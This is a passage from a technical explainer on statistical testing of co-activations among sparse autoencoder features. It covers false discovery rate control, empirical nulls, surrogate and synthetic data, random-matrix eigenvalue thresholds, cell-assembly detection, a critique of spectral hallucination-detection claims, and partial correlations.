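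For rare features, the adjustment removes fewer discoveries than its reputation suggests. Going from four shared tokens to five lowers the p-value by a factor of 54, so adjusting by a factor of 19 means a pair needs at most one more shared token to pass. In the case with 20,000 discoveries, the adjustment would discard the 6,000 pairs that share exactly four tokens and keep the other 14,000. It does not correct p-values that are themselves wrong, for example because the test ignored runs of activity.

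### A procedure designed for correlations

Cai and Liu (2016), in *Large-Scale Multiple Testing of Correlations*, developed a procedure for the dependence found in correlation matrices. With p features and a target α, it has these steps:

1. Convert each correlation into a statistic T that is roughly standard normal when the null is true.
2. For each cut-off t, estimate the number of false pairs as the normal tail probability beyond ±t times the number of pairs.
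3. Choose the smallest t at which this estimate is at most α times the number of pairs with |T| ≥ t, searching only up to √(4 log p − 2 log log p).
4. If no cut-off in that range qualifies, use √(4 log p).

Without the upper limit in step 3, this procedure would be Benjamini-Hochberg. The limit matters when there are few real associations, because the list of discoveries is then short and one or two chance pairs can make up much of it. Cai and Liu note that in this situation Benjamini-Hochberg has a lasting chance of producing a mostly false list, even if all the tests are independent.

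For 16,384 features, the search for a threshold stops at 5.85, where the normal tail predicts 0.6 false pairs. The fallback threshold is 6.23, where the normal tail predicts 0.06, so it is nearly as strict as Bonferroni. In the running example, the search would cover minimum co-counts of up to five shared tokens, and the fallback would require seven if none of those minimums met the target.

The first step does not suit rare on/off features. Cai and Liu's standard error grows with the heaviness of the variables' tails, which is correct for the family of distributions they study but not for independent on/off features. At a firing rate of 0.001 it is about 18 times too large, and a pair with five shared tokens would drop from a z-score of 15.5 to 0.85. *The significance of neural inter-frequency power correlations* takes a better route, simulating the null distribution and keeping only the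 multiple-testing stage. With SAE features, exact p-values can take the place of the simulation. (For dense neurons, RDocumentation lists R functions for Cai and Liu's normal version, Benjamini-Hochberg and several family-wise procedures.)

Their theory also limits how many strong correlates each variable may have. The limit grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of variables, and that cube root is about 25 for 16,384 features. A dictionary with large families of near-copies could exceed this limit.

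### Fitting the null to the data

The statistician Bradley Efron proposed estimating the null distribution from the tests themselves. The method assumes that most pairs are unrelated, so the middle of the histogram of z-scores should mostly reflect chance. It fits a normal distribution to that middle and uses the fitted mean and standard deviation instead of 0 and 1. If the fitted mean is 0 and the fitted standard deviation is 1.5, a z-score of 6 becomes 4.

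Efron's local FDR is the probability that a pair with a particular score is unrelated:

local FDR(z) = π₀ f₀(z) / f(z),

where π₀ is the share of unrelated pairs, f₀ is the density of their scores and f is the density of all scores. The 8.4% for pairs with exactly four shared tokens is a local FDR, with π₀ set to 1.

For dense neurons, an empirical null can correct for dependence between tokens without modeling it, because the extra noise widens the middle of the histogram too. However, it corrects every pair by the same amount, even though autocorrelation differs between pairs. Du and colleagues add that correlation between the tests can also make the middle wider or narrower than the theoretical null.

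Co-counts for rare features have no bell-shaped middle to fit, but the share of pairs with a co-count of zero can be fitted instead. In the case with busy tokens, 75.7% of pairs share no token, which fits a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.28 instead of 0.1. That distribution predicts about 27,000 pairs with four or more shared tokens, more than enough to account for the 22,500.

Here the fitted null removed a nuisance effect. It would also remove real weak links if most pairs of features had them, because it treats whatever is typical as chance. An empirical null can therefore identify pairs that are unusual for their dictionary, but it cannot show that features in general are unrelated. It is safest to report results under both the theoretical and the fitted null, and to look for the cause if they differ much.

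### The co-activation graph of a single-cell model

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, published in March 2026, used the permutation threshold of p < 0.001 mentioned earlier to build a co-activation graph for each of the 18 layers of Geneformer, a model that reads a cell as a sequence of genes. It then grouped the linked features into 6 to 12 modules per layer. The roughly 4 million positions came from 2,000 cells with about 2,028 genes each, and the SAEs kept 32 features active at each position.

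The paper does not mention a correction for multiple testing of these edges, but the edge counts it reports suggest that the lack of one did little harm. Layer 0 has 4,608 features and 10,614,528 pairs, so the threshold admits about 10,615 false edges if the null is right. The graph has 446,324 edges, so the estimated false discovery rate is 2.4%. Layer 16 has 4,538 active features, which similarly gives about 10,294 false edges. Its graph has 327,895 edges, so the estimated rate is 3.1%.

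The result therefore depends on what was shuffled in the permutation, which the paper does not specify. Shuffling single positions would ignore the dependence between genes in the same cell. On a normal approximation, the threshold lies 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. If dependence made the noise 1.8 times as large for every pair, equivalent to an effective sample size of just under a third of the positions, 4.2% of unrelated pairs would pass, the same as the share of all pairs that have an edge in layer 0. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole graph, since the graph's modules match recognisable biological themes such as the cell cycle and translation, but it could explain much more than 2.4% of the edges.

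### Running the whole pipeline on data with a known answer

Errors can build up across steps even when each step is sound. Gölz, Hasija and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Complete Correlation Structure in Large-Scale High-Dimensional Data Sets*, criticise a method that first counts the components that several datasets share, then tests which datasets share each one. Each step limits its own false alarms, but if the first admits a component that no datasets share, the second tends to find it significant everywhere, because its test assumes the component is real. A co-activation study that first selects edges and then looks for hubs has the same weakness.

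Surrogate data should therefore go through every step, including filtering features and choosing thresholds. Shuffling each feature separately is a good first check, but it breaks up the near-copies and so hides the bursts that Kanduri and colleagues observed. A better surrogate splits the features at random into two halves and shuffles whole documents for one half, moving all its features together. This keeps the dependence within each half but leaves the 67,108,864 pairs across the halves unrelated, apart from any common dependence on position. Repeating this a few dozen times gives the average number of false edges and shows how much that number varies.

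Surrogates cannot measure power, the share of real associations that the pipeline finds. Measuring it requires synthetic data with planted associations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a generator that also has 16,384 features. For each sample, it draws one normally distributed number per feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set to give the right firing rate. The generator produces about 300,000 samples per second on one GPU, so a dataset the size of the running example takes about a third of a second.

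The correlation between the underlying normal numbers, called the latent correlation, has to be quite large before rare features show it. For two features with firing rates of 0.001 on 100,000 tokens:

| Latent correlation | Expected co-count | Chance of sharing four or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0004% |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 79% |

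The benchmark's default settings produce latent correlations with a typical size of about 0.05. Among rare features, a pipeline would miss almost all of these correlations with 100,000 tokens and would need about 70 million tokens to detect four out of five. A graph may therefore have few edges because the sample was too small.

The default settings are also unsuitable for measuring the FDR, because they correlate almost every pair, leaving almost no true nulls. They place 10,880 features in a hierarchy where a child fires only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. A researcher should switch off the hierarchy, then set the correlations to zero for most features and to known nonzero values among the rest. The researcher should report the number of false pairs, how much it varies across repeated runs, and the power at each firing rate and strength of association.

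The generator supplies both the true firings and the activations for training an SAE, so the pipeline is worth testing on the true firings first. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that no SAE recovered the true features perfectly and that SAEs can merge correlated features into one. Even a perfect test would miss an association between merged features. They warn that the generator simplifies the dependencies in real networks. It also draws every sample independently, so tests on its data cannot reveal errors caused by runs or documents.

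### Held-out replication and a minimum effect size

A replication tests only the shortlisted pairs, using new documents. Suppose the shortlist is the 20,000 pairs with four or more shared tokens, and 516 of them are false. On another 100,000 tokens, an unrelated pair shares two or more with a probability of 0.0047, so requiring at least two shared tokens leaves about 2.4 false pairs. A real pair with an expected co-count of five passes 96% of the time.

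The new documents also give a less biased estimate of an association's strength. A pair with a true expected co-count of one reaches four in about 2% of samples. Selecting the pair because of that count overestimates the association fourfold, but its co-count on new text will again average one. Replication does not remove the effect of a shared cause such as code, because the new documents will contain it too.

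Du and colleagues calculate a test statistic in each half of the data and multiply the two. For an unrelated pair, the product should be positive as often as negative, so the number of large negative products estimates the number of false pairs among the large positive ones. This suits dense neurons but fails for rare features. With two samples of 100,000 tokens, about 1.2 million unrelated pairs would share a token in both and have a product of at least 8.1. Practically no pair would have a product below −8.1, so the estimated number of false discoveries would be zero.

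With enough tokens, even a trivial association replicates. At a billion tokens, two features with firing rates of 0.001 have an expected co-count of 1,000, and an excess of 20% is significant after Bonferroni correction. At a trillion tokens, an excess of 0.6% is enough. In the Geneformer graph, a pair with average firing rates has an expected co-count of about 196, so an edge may mean only that two features fire together 22% more often than chance, a PMI of 0.29 bits.

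The solution is to choose a minimum effect size in advance and test against it. For example, claiming that pairs fire together at more than twice the chance rate requires doubling the expected co-count in the null. In the running example, the expected co-count becomes 0.2, and the null predicts about 7,600 pairs with four or more shared tokens and 300 with five or more. The list of 20,000 pairs no longer supports the claim because its estimated FDR is 38%, but the 14,000 pairs with five or more shared tokens still do, with an estimated FDR of 2.2%.

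A minimum effect size cannot replace the significance test. The Geneformer study also compared features in different layers over 500,000 positions, and called a feature an "information highway" if its PMI with at least one feature in the later layer exceeded 3. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of features qualified. An average feature would need about 190 shared positions to pass this threshold, which would not happen by chance. But two features that are each active on 200 positions reach a PMI of 3.6 by sharing just one, so if a rare feature is compared with 100 others like it, at least one pair will almost certainly pass by chance. Also requiring a significant co-count would distinguish these cases.

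## Comparing eigenvalues with random-matrix predictions

Pairwise tests miss associations that are shared by many features but too weak to detect in any one pair. Suppose 1,000 of the 16,384 features all have a correlation of 0.002 with each other. Sampling noise gives each correlation a standard deviation of about 0.003, so none of the 499,500 pairs stands out. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix combine the evidence from all these pairs.

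An eigenvector of that matrix is a set of weights, one per feature, whose squares add up to 1. Its eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum of the features, after rescaling each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Uncorrelated features give a variance of 1 whatever the weights. If m features all have correlation ρ with each other, equal weights on them give a variance of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

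which is 3.0 for the 1,000 features above.

### The spread that chance produces

Observed eigenvalues lie well away from 1 even when the features are independent. With 16,384 weights to adjust, some weighted sum will have a large variance in any finite sample. The Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967, describes the resulting spread. For p features, n tokens and q = p/n, the density of eigenvalues at x is

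√((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πqx),

between the edges λ₋ = (1 − √q)² and λ₊ = (1 + √q)², and zero outside them.

In the running example, q is 0.164, so the noise range is 0.354 to 1.973. With only 16,384 tokens it would be 0 to 4, and with 10 million it would be 0.92 to 1.08. If there are fewer tokens than features, a fraction 1 − n/p of the eigenvalues are exactly zero.

The law assumes that all values are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, and that p and n are both large. In *Staircase phase transitions for the extreme eigenvalues of heavy-tailed sample correlation matrices*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute its proof for correlation matrices to Jiang, whose theorem on the largest correlation appeared earlier. The law describes the histogram as a whole, so a few eigenvalues could lie outside the range without contradicting it. Jiang's proof that the largest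 eigenvalue converges to the upper edge also requires a finite fourth moment, which limits how often very large values occur.

For a finite sample, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around that edge on a scale of

(√n + √p)(1/√n + 1/√p)^(1/3) / n,

and in units of this scale it follows the Tracy-Widom distribution. The scale is about 0.001 in the running example. The largest eigenvalue would average 1.972 and exceed 1.974 in only 5% of datasets. *Universality for the largest eigenvalue of sample covariance matrices with general population* (2013) extends the Tracy-Widom result to variables with unequal variances, though in a correlation matrix rescaling has already made the features' variances equal. A cut-off with three decimal places looks wonderfully precise, but for SAE features the assumptions usually fail by far more than 0.001.

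### When a group of features becomes visible

Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché showed in 2005 that a real association has to pass a threshold before it affects the largest eigenvalue. Write ℓ for the population eigenvalue, the value that unlimited data would give. If ℓ is below 1 + √q, the observed eigenvalue disappears into the noise range. Above that threshold it separates from the range, at

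ℓ(1 + q/(ℓ − 1)),

which is always larger than ℓ. (Physicists know this as the retarded-learning transition, the name that Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, use in their lectures.)

Noise also turns the observed eigenvector away from the true one. *Singular vectors of sums of rectangular random matrices* (2023) describes the inflation and the rotation together, and notes that both have explicit formulas when the signals are few. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, analyse that case. For a correlation matrix, the squared cosine of the angle between the observed and true eigenvectors is

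(1 − q/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + q/(ℓ − 1)).

In the running example, the threshold is 1.405. A group of ten features with equal mutual correlation ρ has ℓ = 1 + 9ρ, so it becomes visible only when ρ exceeds about 0.045. The table applies the formulas to such a group, assuming dense, well-behaved activations.

| Mutual correlation | Population eigenvalue | Observed eigenvalue | Squared cosine with the true eigenvector |
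|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.27 | within the noise range | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 5.70 | 0.96 |

At a correlation of 0.05, the eigenvalue is an outlier, but its eigenvector is mostly noise. Inferring group membership from the largest weights would therefore produce many errors.

Small groups are easier to find by testing pairs. By the earlier formula for the largest correlation, the cut-off for a single pair of well-behaved neurons is near 0.02, so pairwise tests would detect every correlation among the ten neurons with a mutual correlation of 0.03, even though the group produces no outlier eigenvalue. A group of 100 needs a mutual correlation of only 0.004 to produce an outlier, which is far too small for any pairwise test to detect. The two methods are about equally sensitive for groups of around 20.

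A single pair of features adds an outlier eigenvalue if its correlation exceeds 0.405. Near-copies in an SAE dictionary easily reach that. Rare features with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 have a phi coefficient above 0.67, so a dictionary with hundreds of such pairs would have hundreds of outliers even if the model's own structure contributed none.

### What one busy token can do

A feature with a firing rate of 0.001 is far from normally distributed. After rescaling, its value is −0.03 on a silent token and 31.6 on an active one. Its kurtosis, the average fourth power of the rescaled values, is about 998, compared with 3 for a normal variable. Because the fourth moment is finite, Jiang's theorem applies in the limit, but as with the largest correlation, 100,000 tokens are too few to rely on that limit.

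One token with many active features can produce an outlier eigenvalue by itself. To see when this happens, let y be the vector of a token's rescaled feature values, divided by √n. The correlation matrix R is the sum of yyᵀ over all tokens, so for any one token R = R′ + yyᵀ, where R′ is the sum over the other tokens.

1. A number λ above the noise range is an eigenvalue of R exactly when yᵀ(λI − R′)⁻¹y = 1.
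2. If y has no special relation to the other tokens, the left side is roughly |y|²G(λ), where G(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − μ) over the eigenvalues μ of R′.
3. G(λ) shrinks as λ moves away from the range. Its maximum is at the upper edge, where the Marchenko-Pastur law gives 1/(√q(1 + √q)).
4. An outlier therefore appears only if |y|² exceeds √q(1 + √q), which is 0.569 here.
5. Each active feature adds 31.6²/100,000, or 0.00999, to |y|², and silent features add almost nothing. Reaching 0.569 takes 57 active features.

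The average token has 16 active features. With n tokens and p features, a single token can produce an outlier eigenvalue if it has more than 1 + √(n/p) times the average number of active features. That threshold is 3.5 times the average here and would be about 26 times with 10 million tokens, so this is mostly a problem of small samples. A TopK SAE that activates the same number of features on every token avoids it, as long as the analysis uses on/off values.

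A token with 100 active features would produce an eigenvalue of 2.20, as would ten features with a mutual correlation of 0.093 throughout the text.

With graded activations, an outlying eigenvalue can also arise by accident when several features peak on the same token. Li, Lin and colleagues show that a single huge value cannot create an outlier in a correlation matrix, because rescaling divides it by the feature's own standard deviation. Two features peaking together are enough when there are fewer features than tokens. If each owes nearly all its variance to that token, the eigenvalue is 2(1 + q), or 2.33 in the running example. Three such features give 3(1 + q/2), or 3.25. Two exact duplicates would also give 2.33, so the eigenvalue cannot be used to distinguish a duplicated feature from a single odd token. In large samples, such collisions occur by chance if the probability of a value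 beyond t falls more slowly than t⁻³.

### Results for sparse matrices

Mathematicians have studied the same problem in random graphs that link two sets of points, which can stand for features and tokens. *Extremal eigenvalues of critical Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2019) treats the simpler case of a single set and finds that the outlier eigenvalues of a sparse graph correspond to the points with unusually many links.

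*Extreme singular values of inhomogeneous sparse random rectangular matrices* (Dumitriu and Zhu, 2022) proves that, for links between two sets, no outliers remain once the probability of a link is far above log(n)/n. For 100,000 tokens, log(n)/n is about 0.0001, so a firing rate of 0.001 seems to leave some margin. *Singular values of sparse random rectangular matrices* (Dumitriu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that near this boundary, as the matrix becomes sparser, outliers appear first above the noise range and then on both sides of it. Their positions depend on the points with the most and fewest links.

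*Delocalized region of bipartite Erdős-Rényi graphs* (Alt and Wald, 2026) gives limits for both rows and columns. If no row or column exceeds its limit, the eigenvectors with eigenvalues from just above the lower edge upwards stay spread over many coordinates. In the running example, the limit is again 57 active features for a token, and about 141 firings for a feature. If every feature fired independently with a probability of 0.001, the busiest of the 100,000 tokens would have about 37 active features, well below the limit. But about one of the 16,384 features would reach 141 firings by chance. That could add an outlier to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, but not to those of a correlation matrix, where every feature has the same variance, which is a good reason to prefer correlations for rare features.

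The Tracy-Widom cut-off needs stronger conditions. *Local law and Tracy-Widom limit for sparse sample covariance matrices* (Hwang, Lee and Schnelli, 2018) proves that the Tracy-Widom limit still holds, around a shifted edge, if the firing rate is much larger than N^(−2/3). For the 100,000 tokens, this threshold is about 0.0005, and a rate of 0.001 is only twice as large. At rates well below N^(−1/3), or about 2%, the shift is larger than the random fluctuation, so the test is wrong if it omits the shift. The theorem covers covariance matrices of independent values, and applying its correction to correlations would need a separate argument.

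Fixing both margins also changes the edge. *Rank-One Signal Recovery in Sparse Wishart Noise* (2026) includes the case in which every row has the same number of nonzero entries, and so does every column. If each feature fires a times and each token has s active features, a formula for infinite trees gives an edge of (√(a − 1) + √(s − 1))². With 100 firings per feature and an average of 16.4 active features per token, the edge is about 1.93 after dividing by the variance of a feature's record. An eigenvalue of 1.95 would be an outlier under this null but not under the Marchenko-Pastur law.

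The same paper describes a trivial outlier eigenvalue in the raw co-count matrix, equal to the product of the two totals. In the running example it is about 1,638, compared with a noise edge of about 192. It comes only from the average firing rate, and subtracting each feature's mean removes it. Cosine similarities between raw activation records are computed without this subtraction, so their leading eigenvalue is a poor measure of association.

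### Uneven tokens, runs of activity and shared modes

A shared mode is an eigenvector with similar weights on nearly every feature. In stock prices, as Masuda and colleagues mention, the leading component is often the trend of the whole market. The equivalent for SAE features is the number of active features per token. When firing rates are equal, the variance of the equally weighted sum is almost exactly

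V / k̄,

the variance of the number of active features divided by its mean. The leading eigenvalue cannot be smaller than this.

In the earlier case, where 10% of the tokens hold half of all firings, the phi of every pair is only about 0.002, but V/k̄ is 30, about 15 times the upper edge. If every token has exactly the same number of active features, V and the corresponding eigenvalue are both zero, so a strict activity budget appears at the bottom of the spectrum, which few people examine.

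Subtracting the shared mode does not restore the Marchenko-Pastur range, because busy tokens still have more variance than quiet ones. Chapon, Couillet and colleagues (2012) study noise whose variance differs between samples in *The outliers among the singular values of large rectangular random matrices*. The noise range then has a different shape and can split into separate intervals, with outliers in the gaps. For the busy tokens above, the upper edge is about 3.1 under the generalised law. A researcher who kept the cut-off of 1.973 would accept every eigenvalue between the two values as structure.

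Runs of activity widen the range further. If all features are independent but have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, the upper edge rises to about 6.1. Replacing n with the effective sample size of 10,500 gives only 5.1. The effective sample size corrects the variance of a single correlation, but the largest eigenvalue also depends on how the autocorrelation divides each feature's variance between slow and fast fluctuations.

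| Null model for the running example | Upper edge |
|---|---|
| Independent values, Marchenko-Pastur law | 1.97 |
| Both margins fixed exactly | 1.93 |
| Half of all firings on 10% of tokens, shared mode removed | 3.1 |
| Lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9 in every feature | 6.1 |

### The precedent of cell assemblies

For years, neuroscientists have used eigenvalues to look for co-active groups. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that the brain works with cell assemblies, groups of neurons that fire together. Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011) built on work by Peyrache and colleagues to develop a method for finding them, described in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*. The method counts each neuron's spikes in short time bins, rescales the counts, calculates the correlation matrix and takes the number of eigenvalues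 above the Marchenko-Pastur edge as the number of assemblies.

They tested it on simulated neurons that averaged one spike per bin over 8,000 bins. In one test, four of 32 neurons fired six to nine spikes together in 0.5% of the bins, and exactly one eigenvalue lay above the edge. With three such assemblies, three eigenvalues lay above it. When assembly neurons fired fewer than five spikes in those bins, the method undercounted the assemblies, as expected below a detection threshold. The method also needed more bins than neurons.

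A count with a mean of one spike has a kurtosis of 4, compared with 998 for a feature in the running example. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues mention similar results at other firing rates without showing them, so their simulations only weakly support using the cut-off on rare features.

Their warning about overlap applies better to SAE features. When two simulated assemblies of five neurons shared two members, the individual eigenvectors no longer matched the assemblies, because eigenvectors must be orthogonal and the weight vectors of overlapping groups are not. If the two groups are equally strong, one eigenvector tends towards the sum of their weight vectors and the other towards the difference. Many SAE features could plausibly belong to several groups, so an eigenvector is a poor definition of a group even when its eigenvalue is clearly significant.

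Independent component analysis (ICA) can help here by searching the space spanned by the significant eigenvectors for directions along which activity is as far from normally distributed as possible. These directions tend to match the separate groups. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, a study of memory and decision areas, applies the Marchenko-Pastur cut-off and then ICA to spikes in 20-millisecond bins. *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains mediate distinct cortical* does much the same for neurons in the prefrontal cortex, so the cut-off is still standard practice.

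The random-matrix formula has failed on other kinds of recording. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* compares it with surrogates made by shifting each neuron's activity in time. The formula was faster, but it produced spurious assemblies in which no neuron had a particularly large weight. An extra test addressed this by discarding any assembly whose weights looked like draws from a normal distribution.

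### Testing eigenvalues with surrogates

In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which compares observed eigenvalues with those of random data of the same size. The method is suitable for SAE features when the random data is replaced with surrogates that keep the awkward properties of real activations.

1. Leave out the first token of each text and drop features with only a handful of firings. Rescale the rest and compute the leading eigenvalues.
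2. Check for a shared mode. If the leading eigenvector has the same sign and similar weights on nearly all features, regress each feature on the number of active features per token and keep the residuals.
3. Generate at least 19 surrogates, treat them in exactly the same way, and record the largest eigenvalue of each. An observed eigenvalue above all 19 has a p-value of 0.05.
4. For each outlier, list the features with the largest weights and the tokens that contribute most to its variance.
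5. Split the documents into two halves, compute the eigenvectors in each, and keep those that match.

The computation is modest. An iterative solver only has to multiply the activation matrix by a vector repeatedly, and in the running example that matrix has just 1.6 million non-zero entries. The solver never has to build the full correlation matrix, which has 268 million entries.

No common surrogate preserves everything. Trades that keep both margins destroy runs of activity, while shuffling whole documents separately for each feature keeps the runs but changes the token totals. The safest approach is to use both surrogates and count an eigenvalue as an outlier only if it exceeds both cut-offs. This is a rule of thumb rather than an exact test, because real data have both uneven token totals and runs.

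Step 2 can remove too much. A leading eigenvector that covers a third of the dictionary may represent a large group, perhaps every feature that responds to code, and subtracting it would hide that group. The quantity 1/Σv⁴, where v runs over the eigenvector's weights, estimates how many features it covers. It is 10 for ten equal weights and 16,384 when all 16,384 features have equal weight. Step 3 compares each eigenvalue with the *largest* surrogate value, which makes the test somewhat strict after the first few outliers, because the eigenvalues always average 1 and large ones lower the rest.

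Measuring how much each token contributes to the variance along an eigenvector can distinguish a group of features that fire together throughout the text from an accident of a few tokens. In the running example, the token with 100 active features would supply about 35% of the variance along its eigenvector, whereas a group would spread that variance over many tokens. Deleting the most influential tokens and recomputing the eigenvalue checks this directly.

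Outliers can also be checked by splitting the documents into two halves and comparing the eigenvectors. An outlier that comes from one token can appear in only one half. For ten features with a mutual correlation of 0.1, theory predicts a cosine of about 0.44 between the eigenvectors from the two halves. Two unrelated directions among 16,384 features would typically have a cosine of about 0.008, so 0.44 is strong evidence of replication, though it looks low. Each half has fewer tokens and therefore a higher detection threshold, so groups of ten with a mutual correlation between 0.045 and 0.064 will be visible in the full data but not in the halves. If several eigenvalues are close together, their eigenvectors can mix differently in each half, so the comparison should be between the spaces they span.

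### The edge is not a border between noise and information

Some recent work on language models gives the Marchenko-Pastur edge a much larger role. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) treats outlier eigenvalues of activations as structured and relevant to the task, and those within the Marchenko-Pastur range as noise-like. The full thesis, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), describes the outliers as carriers of "causal information" and applies the idea to detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output) and compressing networks.

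The detector, EigenTrack, collects activations from several layers over a sliding window of recent tokens. It computes summaries of their eigenvalues, including the distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law, and passes them to a small recurrent network that estimates the risk of hallucination. On HotPotQA questions, with activations from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it reached an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.871 for the best competing method. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. EigenTrack also scored highest on the two smaller LLaMA models. Hallucinated passages had spectra closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

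These are good results for a detector, but they do not establish that the Marchenko-Pastur law separates noise from information. The main results use windows of 30 tokens. With 2,048 coordinates, for example, at least 2,018 eigenvalues would be zero whatever the model was doing, and for independent values of equal variance the other 30 should lie between about 53 and 86. But neighbouring tokens are far from independent, and Delisle and Tan found that one direction can hold nearly all the variance. The distance from the law therefore depends on many properties of the activations. A classifier can still use that distance, as it could any other summary. The reported ablations vary only the window length and the number of tokens, so they do not show how much the comparison with the law contributes. The experiment also created hallucinations partly by giving the model questions that its context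 could not answer, so the detector may respond to the mismatch between question and context.

The compression method, RMT-KD, projects a layer's activations onto the eigenvectors above the estimated edge and retrains the smaller network to imitate the previous one. It cut BERT-base, an older language model, by 80.9% while average accuracy over three tasks rose by 1.8%. But retraining gives the network a chance to recover what the projection removed. The edge is also adjustable, because the method estimates the noise variance from a chosen quantile of the eigenvalues. Quantiles near the median worked best, and higher ones reduced accuracy, which suggests that some directions below the higher edges were useful. The experiment supports cutting small principal components and retraining. Showing that the outliers are causal would take interventions on those directions, compared with equally large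 changes to others. (The summary also gives 1 + √q as the threshold for the variance that a signal *adds* to the noise. That is the threshold for the total, and the added part needs to exceed only √q. The slip does not affect RMT-KD, which uses the edge.)

Eigenvalues inside the range can reflect real associations, such as the one among the ten neurons with a mutual correlation of 0.03. It would take about 225,000 tokens for that association to produce a visible outlier. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes the same point for correlations between tokens a fixed distance apart. With P examples, the sampling noise is of order 1/√P, and a correlation must exceed that noise to be resolved. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), which uses the edge of such a range to sort the updates of a training algorithm, describes the edge as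 "neither an exact signal-noise separator" nor a reason to discard what lies below it.

The number of outliers therefore depends partly on sample size. If the i-th strongest pattern has a population eigenvalue of 1 + 30/i, then 74 patterns exceed the threshold with 100,000 tokens and about 740 do with 10 million tokens from the same model. The standard threshold also assumes only a handful of signals. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, analyse the case in which the number of signals grows in proportion to the size of the matrix, which may describe a language model better.

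Outliers also don't have to be useful. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained small image classifiers and compared the spectra of their weights, not their activations, with the Marchenko-Pastur law. In a network that learned from correct labels and reached 98.3% test accuracy, 6.4% of the first layer's eigenvalues were outliers. In a network that memorised random labels and reached 9.9% test accuracy, 76% were. On Ettori's reading, the second network would hold far more information. In a sense it does, since it memorised its training set, but none of that information helps it classify new images.

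A power-law spectrum, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), is also easy to overinterpret, because many processes can produce one. A group of m features with correlation ρ contributes an eigenvalue of about mρ, so if topic sizes in a corpus follow a power law, the eigenvalues may too, regardless of what the model computes. Uneven token totals and long runs of activity can also increase the largest eigenvalues.

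Loftus's results show that such an exponent can be much more informative in some settings than in others. When the share of wrong labels varied, the tail exponent of one layer's eigenvalues predicted test accuracy with a cross-validated R² of 0.984. When the labels were correct and the network's size and training settings varied instead, R² fell to 0.167, slightly below that of a simple measure of weight size. The estimated exponent for a typical network also ranged from 1.47 to 1.87 depending on how many eigenvalues counted as the tail. A power law in co-activation data is therefore worth comparing with the spectra of surrogates that keep token totals and runs before anyone looks for a mechanism.

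## Separating direct from indirect associations

Two features can be strongly correlated just because both depend on a third. Suppose feature C fires on 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens, and features A and B each fire on a random half of C's tokens and nowhere else. A and B then share about 250 tokens, against an expected 500 × 500 / 100,000 = 2.5, and their phi is 0.497. Every pairwise test described so far would report them as associated. But once we know whether C is active, knowing whether A is active doesn't help predict B.

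### Partial correlation and conditional independence

Two features are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, the state of one does not change the probability that the other fires. A and B are conditionally independent given C. The partial correlation measures a linear version of this. It is the correlation that remains between two variables after subtracting from each its best linear prediction from the others. With a single other variable C, it is

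(r_AB − r_AC r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

A and B each have a phi of 0.705 with C. The partial correlation between A and B given C is zero, because its numerator is their phi of 0.497 minus 0.705 × 0.705, which is also 0.497.

With many variables, the partial correlations come from the precision matrix Ω, which is the inverse of the covariance or correlation matrix. *An integrated method for clustering and association network inference* (2025) gives the formula −Ω_AB / √(Ω_AA Ω_BB). For the three features, Ω is:

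| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.99 | 0 | −1.40 |
| B | 0 | 1.99 | −1.40 |
| C | −1.40 | −1.40 | 2.98 |

The zero removes the edge between A and B, but both keep their edges to C, with partial correlations of 0.58. Ordinary correlations also include dependence transmitted along paths in the graph, as *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) explains. Here, that path runs from A through C to B. If the data are Gaussian, an entry in the precision matrix is zero exactly when the two variables are conditionally independent given all the others. *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) relies on this property.

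Partial correlations depend on which variables are in the matrix. Without C, the partial correlation of A and B goes back to 0.497. An unrecorded common cause, such as a topic that no feature represents, would have the same effect. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) lists unrecorded common causes among the limitations of estimating precision matrices.

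Controlling for a variable can also create an association. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on 100 tokens, and a broad feature fires whenever either of them does. The two narrow features have a partial correlation of −0.999 given the broad one, because if the broad feature is active and one narrow feature is inactive, the other must be active. SAE dictionaries with broad and narrow versions of a concept could contain many such triples, so a negative edge in a partial-correlation graph is weak evidence that two features compete.

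### From matrix inversion to one regression per feature

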